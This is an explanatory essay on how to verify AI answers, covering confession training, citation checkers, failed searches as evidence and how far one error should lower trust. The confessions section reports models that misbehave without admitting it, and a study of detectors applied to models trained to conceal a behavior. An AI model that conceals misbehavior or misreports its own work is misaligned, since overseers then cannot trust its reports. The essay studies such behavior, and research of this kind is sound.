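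The attempts also have to be independent. Asking again in the same conversation leaves the earlier answer in view, and models tend to stick to it. Huang and Zhang tested moral questions on which a model's answers varied. They put the model's less common verdict in the conversation and asked again without pressure. The models switched away from that verdict only about half as often as they would have if it had no effect, and even less often when it came with a written rationale.

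Separate chats with web search may all find the same mistaken page, and five matching answers then count as only one source. Asking a different company's model helps, though both models may have learned the same misconception.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models' reports about themselves more reliable. An experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking can produce a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never reduces the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average.

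The model also confessed to hallucinations that hadn't occurred, in 11% of responses across the five hallucination tests reported in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. It hallucinated and confessed in 39.2%, and did neither in 42.2%. The article gives 2.9% for unconfessed hallucinations, but the four shares then add up to only 95.3%. The correct figure is almost certainly 7.6%, which brings the total to 100%. In *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?*, Sharma (2025) also gives 7.6%, read from OpenAI's chart.

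By these figures, the model confessed in 84% of the responses with a hallucination and 21% of those without one. About 22% of its confessions were false. That made confessions a fairly useful signal in these tests, where nearly half the responses contained hallucinations. If the 84% and 21% rates also applied where only 10% of answers were wrong, about 69% of confessions would be false, and an answer without a confession would have about a 2% chance of being wrong.

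These rates apply to a specially trained model and may not hold for ordinary factual questions. Sharma suggests asking ordinary chatbots to add a "Confession" section to their answers, but OpenAI's results don't show that this would work as well. Confessions also mainly concern whether a model followed its instructions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was more likely to miss a failure when it was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. False facts that a model has learned as true are therefore among the errors it is least likely to confess.

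Researchers can't yet solve this problem by looking inside the model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity while the model answers a follow-up question about lying. On models trained to conceal a behavior, the detector's balanced accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

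## Looking an answer up, and what a failed search shows

A user who still doubts a claim after questioning the model has to check it somewhere else. This can also lead to a false accusation if a search finds nothing and the user concludes that the model made the claim up.

The user first breaks the answer into claims that a source could confirm or contradict. The news item that Workloft dismissed contains at least three: that the Model Hardware Standard exists, that Anthropic released it, and that it cut the time needed to re-lock a laser from 150 seconds to 6. The user then looks for the primary source of each claim, such as Anthropic's own site for the release and the quantum computer's maker for the laser, because a news story or another chatbot might repeat the same error. After finding the source, the user reads it to see whether it supports the claim. A statement that recovery takes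 seconds instead of minutes, for example, would support a large speed-up but not the exact figures.

Tay notes that even academic search tools cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. Reading a source is therefore still necessary after confirming that it exists, though this step is easy to skip.

The user should record each result as confirmed, contradicted, partly wrong or not found. A claim is contradicted only if a source conflicts with it. "Not found" describes the search, so the note should include where the user looked, the search terms and the date.

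### How researchers check in practice

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own research. The participants thought aloud as they worked and did not know that the study was about verification. Nine said they did not trust language models, but six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and her colleagues warn that this need may never arise.

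Participants tended to check the source when an answer clashed with what they already knew, while those new to a topic often checked nothing. Readers may therefore check least on unfamiliar subjects, where they are least likely to notice an error.

Some checks nearly produced false accusations. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's summary, and found nothing. Searching for "mind perception" found the passage. Other participants' text searches failed because they misremembered the model's wording or the model had paraphrased the source. Another participant discarded a paper because the search tool Consensus had wrongly labeled it a systematic review, which the participant did not want.

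Other checks were too weak to catch fabrications. One participant asked the model for sources three times and got invented references that looked academic. Another confirmed one quotation, then accepted the next two without checking them. The study had only 16 participants, so it shows how checking can fail but not how often each failure happens.

### When finding nothing is evidence

A search for an invented work almost always fails, so a failed search is informative only if the same search would probably have found a real one. If the search finds a share *q* of real works of this kind, then by Bayes' rule a failure multiplies the odds that the work is invented by about 1/(1 − *q*).

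The table applies this to two base rates. A rate of 2% is high for a published paper's reference list, and 40% is plausible for a small model that writes references from memory.

| Share of real works the search finds | Odds of invention multiplied by | Chance of invention after a failed search (base rate 2%) | Chance of invention after a failed search (base rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4% | 57% |
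| 90% | 10 | 17% | 87% |
| 99% | 100 | 67% | 99% |

Many things lower *q*. Indexes take time to add recent papers, and a paywall can hide the sentence a user is looking for even when the index lists the paper. Translated titles and spelling errors in the records can also make a search fail. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, reports that its automated checker flagged a real paper because its title had been translated into English in a citation. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found an author named Chesñevar listed as "Ches nevar" in a publisher's data.

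Coverage also varies by field. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested their own tool, bibtex-updater, which compares references with several databases. Its results were inconclusive for 14% of real machine learning references and 71% of real biomedical ones.

A user can roughly estimate *q* by running the same search on ten references known to be real, of similar age, field and language. If the search misses three of them, *q* is about 70%, and a failed search multiplies the odds that a reference is fabricated by only about 3.3. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) uses a similar correction on 111 million references. Its estimate of about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 counts only the rise in unmatched titles above the level before language models were widely used, since AI can't have invented the unmatched titles from that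 earlier period.

Several failed searches are stronger evidence than one, but usually not by much, because indexes tend to miss the same obscure, recent or foreign works. If three indexes each missed 10% of real works independently, only one real work in a thousand would be missing from all three. But if 5% of real works of the kind being searched for are in none of the three, three failed searches can multiply the odds that the work is fabricated by at most 20.

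It is often better to check a complete list where the work must appear if it is real, such as a journal's contents page or a court's own register. A mismatch there is much stronger evidence against a reference than an empty search page. Denny and colleagues used conference proceedings this way. One reference gave page 974 as the start of a paper, but no paper in that volume starts there. Another was to a paper that did not appear in the proceedings cited.

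### Citation checkers and the real papers they flag

Software for checking reference lists automates these searches, and researchers can measure its mistakes by checking the same references by hand. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. Seventy-one of the references were sound, and 33 had problems ranging from incorrect identifiers to works that nobody could verify.

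| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 53% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 49% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 69% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 53% |

About half or more of the flags were wrong, even though nearly a third of the references had problems. If only 2% had problems and the tools performed the same way, more than 95% of their flags would be wrong. This test was small, but Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found a similar pattern in a much larger one. They calculate that at a 2% base rate, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker would be right.

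Badalova and Mayr list several causes, including misread PDF files, sensitivity to the format of reference files, limited database coverage and restrictions on automated queries. They advise checking any reference labeled "not found" by hand. A search that never properly ran can even count against a reference. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that searches only Semantic Scholar. If that index is busy and returns nothing, the reference scores zero, and the checker labels any reference scoring below 60 "likely hallucinated".

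Neralla and colleagues report that their checker flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications. Because every reference in the test was fake, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. Their breakdown is more useful to someone checking by hand, because it shows that the fabricated titles often resembled those of real papers but the listed authors rarely matched. It is therefore worth comparing the authors even when a search finds the title.

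Giving a language model access to databases can make it wrongly flag more real references. In tests by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of real references when it judged them from memory and 43% when it could look them up, although with lookup it also caught nearly all the false ones. The models tested with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and real papers are often missing from at least one. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details conflict with a record, and sending anything missing from a single source to a person as "uncertain".

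Encouraging a model to answer "uncertain" also reduces false flags. In a sample of 150 references, Sonnet's rate fell from 12% to 1.5% and GPT-5.1's from 58% to 25%. But among the references it gave a verdict on, Sonnet caught 67% of the false ones, down from 91%.

Models that judge from memory whether a paper is real are most often wrong about recent papers. Eleven models each flagged as fabricated about 95% or more of a set of real biomedical papers dated 2026. In 89% of these false flags, the stated reason was the date, typically that 2026 was "in the future". Workloft's panel of models had rejected a real finding for much the same reason.

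The benchmark at first labeled 52 real papers as hallucinated. When the researchers showed these papers to three language models, the majority verdict was right for only a third of them, compared with 97.5% of 80 fabrications from real incidents. Models can share a bias towards suspicion, so their agreement that a reference is fake is poor evidence against it.

Studies that count invented references can also mistake real papers for fabrications. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted only scores of 80 or more as verified. Naser classed references scoring below 65 as hallucinated, but 8 of the 75 rechecked in a follow-up sample were real. So were 71 of the 75 rechecked with scores from 65 to 79, a range the headline rates also leave out of the verified group. The follow-up checker was a small language model with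 web search, so it could have missed more real papers when its own searches failed.

Denny and colleagues were more cautious. They collected 464 suspicious references from computing education papers, 239 of which had no title match in Semantic Scholar. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and they could show that some of its details were false. Only 30 met that standard. They treat this as a lower bound because a rule this strict will miss some fabricated references.

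### Invented works and real works with wrong details

Of those 30 references, 13 appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 combined a real paper's title with at least some false authors. One credited a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent scholars who had not written it. A model may well have made up the authors, but anyone who said the paper did not exist would be wrong.

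People make mistakes in references too. The pool of 464 included 225 with errors in the author field, most often a missing author. The classification that Denny and colleagues adapted would have counted all 225 as hallucinations. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly labels a reference "fake" if no record of the work exists or if any main detail conflicts with the record, allowing for differences such as name formats. A real paper listed with the wrong journal therefore gets the same label as an invented one.

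Which checker looks best depends on whether flagging a real work cited with wrong details counts as a success or an error. Of the 14 kinds of error in the benchmark by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, four concern works that exist, such as a real paper with the wrong venue or a shortened author list. The researchers compared 20 checker configurations, then rescored them, counting flags on these real works as false accusations. Sixteen changed rank. The original leader, a two-stage system that sent bibtex-updater's uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, had flagged 99% of these works. It lost first place to bibtex-updater alone, which had flagged 60%. The researchers had developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so both systems probably score higher than they would elsewhere.

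Both rankings are valid for different purposes. An editor tidying a reference list wants to know about an incorrect venue, but someone deciding whether to punish an author needs to know whether the work was invented.

Those punishments can be severe. ICLR rejected all submissions with confirmed hallucinated references in 2026. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, and their authors had to resubmit through the normal process. arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, can suspend authors for a year. According to CERN Courier (2026), the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence" of hallucinated AI output, and some authors must then pass peer review elsewhere before they can post freely again.

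Both conferences had people confirm what the software flagged. ICLR says its checker had a "significant false positive rate", so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. But human review only prevents false accusations if the reviewers know what they are looking for. ICLR's account covers both references to nonexistent documents and references with "egregiously incorrect" details, but ICLR does not say how wrong a detail must be to count as more than an ordinary mistake.

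ICML, another machine learning conference, defines hallucinated references more clearly in its 2026 instructions. A reference counts as hallucinated if no work has a similar title, if it adds authors who did not write the work, or if there is no evidence that the venue exists. It does not count if it is missing a few authors, gives a real but incorrect venue, or has an author list copied from another paper, which ICML notes is a common software error. Organizers want reports only of papers with at least two hallucinated references, or one along with other signs of careless AI use. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger present the ICML and ICLR definitions as conflicting, but ICML says its list follows ICLR's guidance, so the two may have differed less in practice.

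### One reference and three failed searches

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot without web search cites a 2024 article called "Heat Pumps in Listed Timber Houses" for a claim about moisture damage. The citation lists two German engineers as authors and pages 41 to 58 of a regional building journal. The user searches Google Scholar, the publication registry Crossref and the open web for the title and finds nothing.

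Suppose the chatbot invents 40% of such references. To test the searches, the user looks up ten articles that the journal did publish, using English versions of their titles. All three searches find the same six, so *q* is about 60%. Together, the three failed searches for the chatbot's reference multiply the odds of invention by 2.5, which raises the chance from 40% to about 63%. Treating the failures as independent would give 91%, which is wrong because if the article has a German title, all three searches would miss it for the same reason.

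A fair verdict at this point would be that three searches on 5 December did not find the article under its English title, that the journal's contents page has not yet been checked, and that the article should not be cited until it is confirmed. This justifies leaving the reference out of a report, but the chance that the article is real is still more than one in three.

The contents page for that volume could settle the question. If it lists an article by the same engineers, on the same pages, under a German title with the same meaning, the reference is real and only needs its original title. If the title matches but the authors don't, the work exists and the chatbot has credited the wrong people. Either way, the user still has to read the article to see whether it supports the claim.

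If another article fills pages 41 to 58 and nothing similar appears in the volume, the user can say that the journal did not publish this article there. The user would still need to check the claim about moisture damage separately.

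## How far one error should lower trust

A user who has confirmed that one answer was false must still decide how much to trust the system's other answers. In several experiments, people who saw an automated aid make mistakes chose not to rely on it, even though it made fewer mistakes than they did. Working out how much a single error should count helps show whether such a reaction is too strong.

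### What one error is worth

One error should change an estimate of a system's error rate a lot if the estimate rests on little evidence, and hardly at all if it rests on a long record. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot gets 5% of a certain kind of question wrong, and is about as sure of this as if they had checked 20 answers and found 1 wrong. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate rises to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. That is almost double, but the user should still expect about nine in ten answers to be right.

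If the estimated error rate is *p* and carries as much weight as *n* checked answers, one error raises it to (*np* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Each row of the table starts from an estimate of 5%.

| What the estimate of 5% is worth | After one error | After two errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 checked answers | 21% | 32% |
| 20 checked answers | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 checked answers | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 500 checked answers | 5.2% | 5.4% |

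Choosing *n* takes some judgement. A user's own log for the same model and kind of question counts in full. A published error rate may come from thousands of answers, but if the questions were harder or the model was older, it may count for no more than 20 answers from the user's log.

A right answer should change the estimated error rate far less than a wrong one. If the 5% estimate carries as much weight as 20 answers, one more right answer lowers it only to 4.8%, and after an error it takes 19 right answers to bring it back to 5%. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an automated aid's failures affected people's trust more than its correct recommendations did. That alone doesn't make those people unreasonable, because when a system is usually right, a failure is more informative than a correct recommendation.

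The order of the answers makes no difference to the calculation, provided the system hasn't changed in the meantime. But people seem to give early failures extra weight. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI system fail from the start followed its advice less. In their first experiment, they made sure their simulated AI gave no wrong advice in the first ten cases, so that a bad first impression would not distort the results.

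A single error can be enough to change a decision. For the report writer in the earlier example, a 30-minute check was worth doing if a figure had a 15% to 40% chance of being false. At an error rate of 5%, a figure that looked invented had a 13.6% chance of being false, so the writer used it unchecked. One error raises the estimated rate to 9.5%. The same figure then has a 24% chance of being false, and the writer should check it. If the writer couldn't check anything and ignored how the figures looked, giving up on the chatbot and discarding all its figures would make sense only at an error rate above 20%. The estimate would pass 20% only after four errors in a row.

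This arithmetic applies to one kind of question at a time and assumes that the user didn't single out odd-looking answers to check. It counts an answer as right only if the user has verified it.

### People who abandon a better aid

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each shown for three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. After deciding whether they had seen a soldier, the students saw the result from an automated "contrast detector". After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. They then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision.

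Even among the students who learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose to rely on their own decisions. In a related study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students did the same after learning that their aid had made half as many errors as they had.

A mistaken estimate can't easily explain these choices, because the students had just seen the error counts. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish between misjudging how useful an aid is and knowingly choosing the option with the worse expected result. Someone who updates too far after an error is misjudging the aid. Some of the students may have knowingly chosen the worse option, though others might have doubted the counts or expected to improve. In one of the experiments, 23% gave as their reason that they trusted the detector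 less than they trusted themselves.

When the detector gave its verdict first, students more often made the opposite mistake of following it too much, whether its accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. Their error rate was 27% on slides where the detector was wrong and 13% where it was right. The two results are hard to compare directly, because one comes from decisions about individual slides and the other from a single choice at the end. But they fit the pattern in the medical studies, where people who had already reached their own conclusion often rejected good advice.

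Knowing why an aid fails can keep people from abandoning it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three more studies with the Fort Sill slides. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions. Those who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more.

Explaining why a detector made an error probably helps by narrowing the cases in which the error is a reason to doubt it. If the detector looks for contrast, for instance, a dark bush might fool it, and that mistake is mainly a reason to doubt it on slides with dark bushes. But the explanation doesn't show how often the detector fails, so it could also lead people to trust a poor detector too much.

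#### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar reaction to statistical forecasts. They illustrate it with a driver who tries a different route and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off their own mistake, but if a GPS device had suggested the route, many would hesitate to use it again.

In the first of the five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw a statistical model's forecasts instead, some did both, and some skipped this stage. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

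The model outperformed people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In the fourth study, people chose between the model and another participant, and the effect remained, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. Nobody can predict a student's career precisely, and a participant who expected a near-perfect model would learn otherwise from 15 forecasts. But the model only had to be better than the human forecaster to be the right choice. Participants who saw only the model's errors had no human errors to compare them with, but those who saw both still turned away from the model, which was the better forecaster.

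After an AI error, it is therefore useful to ask "compared with what?" In *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022), Liang, Sloane and colleagues encouraged participants to rely on an algorithm selectively by telling them how accurate it was and giving them training and feedback on their own accuracy. This doesn't work for everyone, as the students with the contrast detector show. *In Praise of Computation* found that many people switched to preferring an algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't. Giving people some control over the result may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

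Other experiments have found a preference for algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people estimated things such as the popularity of songs or whether two people would be attracted to each other. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

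The two sets of results are compatible if people start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. Participants in the Fort Sill studies followed this pattern. The alternative also matters, because people are less willing to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over a stranger's.

Still, people don't always rely less on a machine after it makes an error. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. One part of the plant failed periodically, but the participants rarely switched between automatic and manual control, even after a failure.

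*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) compared how people reacted to identical records from different sources. Its 900 participants saw lists of eight successes and failures and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Some believed the lists came from an AI model's stock market predictions, some from a human forecaster's, and some from dice. Whether the record was good or bad affected their decisions most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants then learned whether they had done well or badly and chose between AI and human predictions for another round. Learning that they had done badly did not turn them away from the AI any more than from the human.

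That result counts against the idea that people always judge a machine's failures more harshly. The difference may lie in what participants saw. A list marked "failure" doesn't show how badly a forecast missed, and most people expect stock predictions to fail often. A chatbot's error is shown in full, which can make it look much worse.

### Failures on easy questions

People assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. For example, ChatGPT has passed the exam for a Wharton MBA course and has also miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". A person who couldn't count three letters would be unlikely to pass a business exam, so someone who judges ChatGPT as they would a person may conclude from the miscount that the exam result was a fluke.

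One experiment used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and the average person 67%. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a given problem. They expected a problem's difficulty for people to affect ChatGPT about half as strongly as it affected people, but it had no effect on ChatGPT's success.

Next, participants learned how ChatGPT had done on a different problem and revised their prediction. They lowered it more if ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a hard one. This would be sensible for a human, because someone who fails an easy problem is probably weak at mathematics, but both failures should have counted the same for ChatGPT on these problems.

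The same assumption can make people trust AI too much. In a second experiment, the AI solved 66% of the problems whether they were easy or hard, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best plan was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice decisions and saw the result of each before choosing a final plan. When the AI had a name and seemed to type out its answers, 55% chose the best plan and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented the AI as a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave it every problem.

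ChatGPT 3.5 is far behind current models, whose errors may be more or less likely to fall on questions that people find hard. A user can check this by logging a model's errors and noting which ones a person would also be likely to make.

Older experiments with a target-detection aid show how this kind of thinking can hurt performance. In one, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. Participants who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and overruled it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed its help. They did worse overall than the other group.

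Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but the first mistake is easier to understand. The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one much less reasonable than the other. They showed 451 current or expecting parents the more reasonable errors and 454 the less reasonable ones.

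The strange errors reduced trust in the chatbot, Dewey, 75% more than the reasonable errors did. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and links to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen the reasonable ones. Only about 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) later used Dewey, so the link choices are stronger evidence.

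Participants saw only failures, so they had good reason to lower their opinion of Dewey. The strangeness of an error didn't justify lowering it further. It would if chatbots that make strange errors also tend to make many errors, but Dewey doesn't fit this pattern, because most of its answers are highly useful.

### Failures in the news

Many of the AI errors people know about happened to someone else. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on what people conclude from hearing about such errors. In the first, participants read a news story from Arkansas in which either an algorithm or a person cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong.

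On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.84 for the Kentucky official. Two more studies with other stories also found gaps of about half a point, one in a nationally representative sample and the other among people with a background in technology.

Everyone in these three studies read about a failure, so the gap might only mean that people already expected more errors from algorithms. To reduce this problem, Longoni and colleagues told 502 participants in another study that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 to 4.77. These participants also thought algorithms are more alike than people are, and this belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no difference. But when the researchers described the algorithms as very different from one another, the gap disappeared.

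Longoni and colleagues point out that US agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so a failure in one state is weak evidence about another. How much an error in one chatbot should lower trust in another depends on what the two share. Two products that run on the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so an error in one is good evidence about the other. Models from different companies have less in common, although they learn from much of the same text.

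Misconduct can also spread suspicion. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with 720 participants, the assistant was either a chatbot or a person, and in both cases people thought worse of other assistants of the same kind. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked about AIs or humans in general. The misconduct still made people think worse of AIs, but not of humans. These were moral judgements, however, and someone might think AIs capable of wrongdoing without expecting them to get more facts wrong.

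People may judge machines more harshly than humans partly because machines are new to the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions process that missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a six-point scale. The researchers varied whether an algorithm or a human officer had made the errors, and which of the two usually reviewed applications.

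| Usual way of reviewing applications | Rating when the algorithm erred | Rating when the human erred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The gap shrank by more than half when algorithms were the norm, mostly because participants rated the human more harshly. They became only slightly more lenient towards the algorithm. If the same happens with chatbots, growing familiarity may make people less forgiving of human error without making them much more forgiving of AI error.

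#### How much a publicised error should count

A reader who learns of an AI error from the news shouldn't add it to a log as one more wrong answer. The arithmetic at the start of this section works because the user checks answers without knowing in advance which are wrong. But errors reach the news because many people come across them and pass on the most striking ones.

If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and 5% of its answers are wrong, it makes 50 million errors a day. If only one answer in 100,000 is wrong, it still makes 10,000. Either rate would produce an error ridiculous enough for a headline, so a reader is about equally likely to see such a story whichever rate is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a reader who estimated the error rate at 5% before seeing the story should still estimate about 5% afterward.

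The story can still be useful, because it shows that a certain kind of failure exists. Someone who assumed that chatbots copy legal citations from a database might read about lawyers punished for citing fake cases and learn that a chatbot can invent one. That is a good reason to start checking citations, but it doesn't show how often chatbots invent them.

Some reports do contain information about the error rate. If journalists put 200 typical questions to a chatbot and publish all the results, readers can treat the errors much like those in their own log. A single case can also be informative if nearly every failure of its kind becomes public, as with crashes of large passenger planes, because the number of reports is then close to the number of failures. Chatbot errors are far too common and too easily overlooked for nearly all of them to become public.

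Famous successes are a selected sample, just as famous errors are. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that an AI system can contribute to an important mathematical result, but it is no evidence that the system gets most mathematical questions right. Anyone who ignores publicized errors when estimating an error rate should ignore publicized successes too.

### What general warnings do

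A warning that AI can make mistakes gives the user even less information than a news story, since it describes no particular failure. Yet such a warning improved people's judgement in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. About half of the participants saw this notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The table compares their accuracy ratings with those of the other participants, on the same five-point scale.

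| Type of answer | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the hallucinations while belief in the genuine answers stayed the same, so participants told the two apart slightly better. If the warning had only made people more suspicious, all three ratings would have fallen. Participants may have read more carefully. The effect was small, and even with the warning, minor hallucinations scored above the middle of the scale on average.

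Studies of warnings about false news have had less consistent results. Nahar and colleagues cite one by Martel and Rand in which warning labels reduced belief in misinformation, and another by van der Meer and colleagues in which warnings also reduced trust in authentic news.

One likely reason for the difference is how much readers already know. Nahar and colleagues used general questions and left out obscure and polarising topics, so participants could often compare an answer with what they knew, and a warning may have prompted them to do so. Someone reading a news story about that morning's events usually has nothing to compare it with. A warning can't help them recognise which stories are true, so it may mainly make all of them look more doubtful.

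The design of the experiment may also have helped. Two thirds of the answers were false, so extra care had many chances to catch an error. Participants also rated the accuracy of every answer, which most people don't do when they use a chatbot. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. But if the first is right, general warnings do the least harm on familiar subjects and are most likely to cause false accusations when an answer is recent or obscure, like the announcement that Workloft dismissed.

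Warnings that state an error rate have a different weakness. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, 175 students judged whether images of tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always on samples with the same mix of dark and light cells. One group learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure.

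In the second half of the task, the group that had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors on the misleading samples than the group given no figure. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the wording mattered.

Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. Students who had received no figure came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%, although they had followed the wrong advice most often. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. These higher estimates suggest that information about errors can also make people think a system is worse than it is. It is unclear whether this led them to reject more of the correct advice, because the main analysis covered only the samples on which the AI was wrong.

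In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. In a third, people who had both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone. The AI's wrong recommendations all concerned one recognisable type of sample, which neither the percentage nor the warning identified.

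## Reviewing a stream of AI reports

Some people have to judge hundreds of AI outputs. A volunteer who maintains free software may face a queue of long AI-written reports of security flaws, any of which could be real. Doctors who check an AI's diagnoses all day are in a similar position. These reviewers need a policy for the whole queue, including a way to find out whether they are rejecting good reports. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in nurses, pilots and others who work with alarms.

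### What false alarms do to people

Designers usually set an alarm to go off at the slightest deviation, because a missed emergency is worse than a needless alert. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and notes that most of the resulting alarms are false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant. Psychologists call people's tendency to ignore such alarms the cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*.

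Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how 138 students responded to alarms while doing a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

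Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 at random, they will answer about 6 of the true ones and miss 19. About 62 of their 100 decisions will be right, compared with 75 if they ignored every alarm. Answering every alarm would at least catch all 25 emergencies. Likewise, a maintainer who reads a random 15% of reports because 15% are real will miss 85% of the real flaws.

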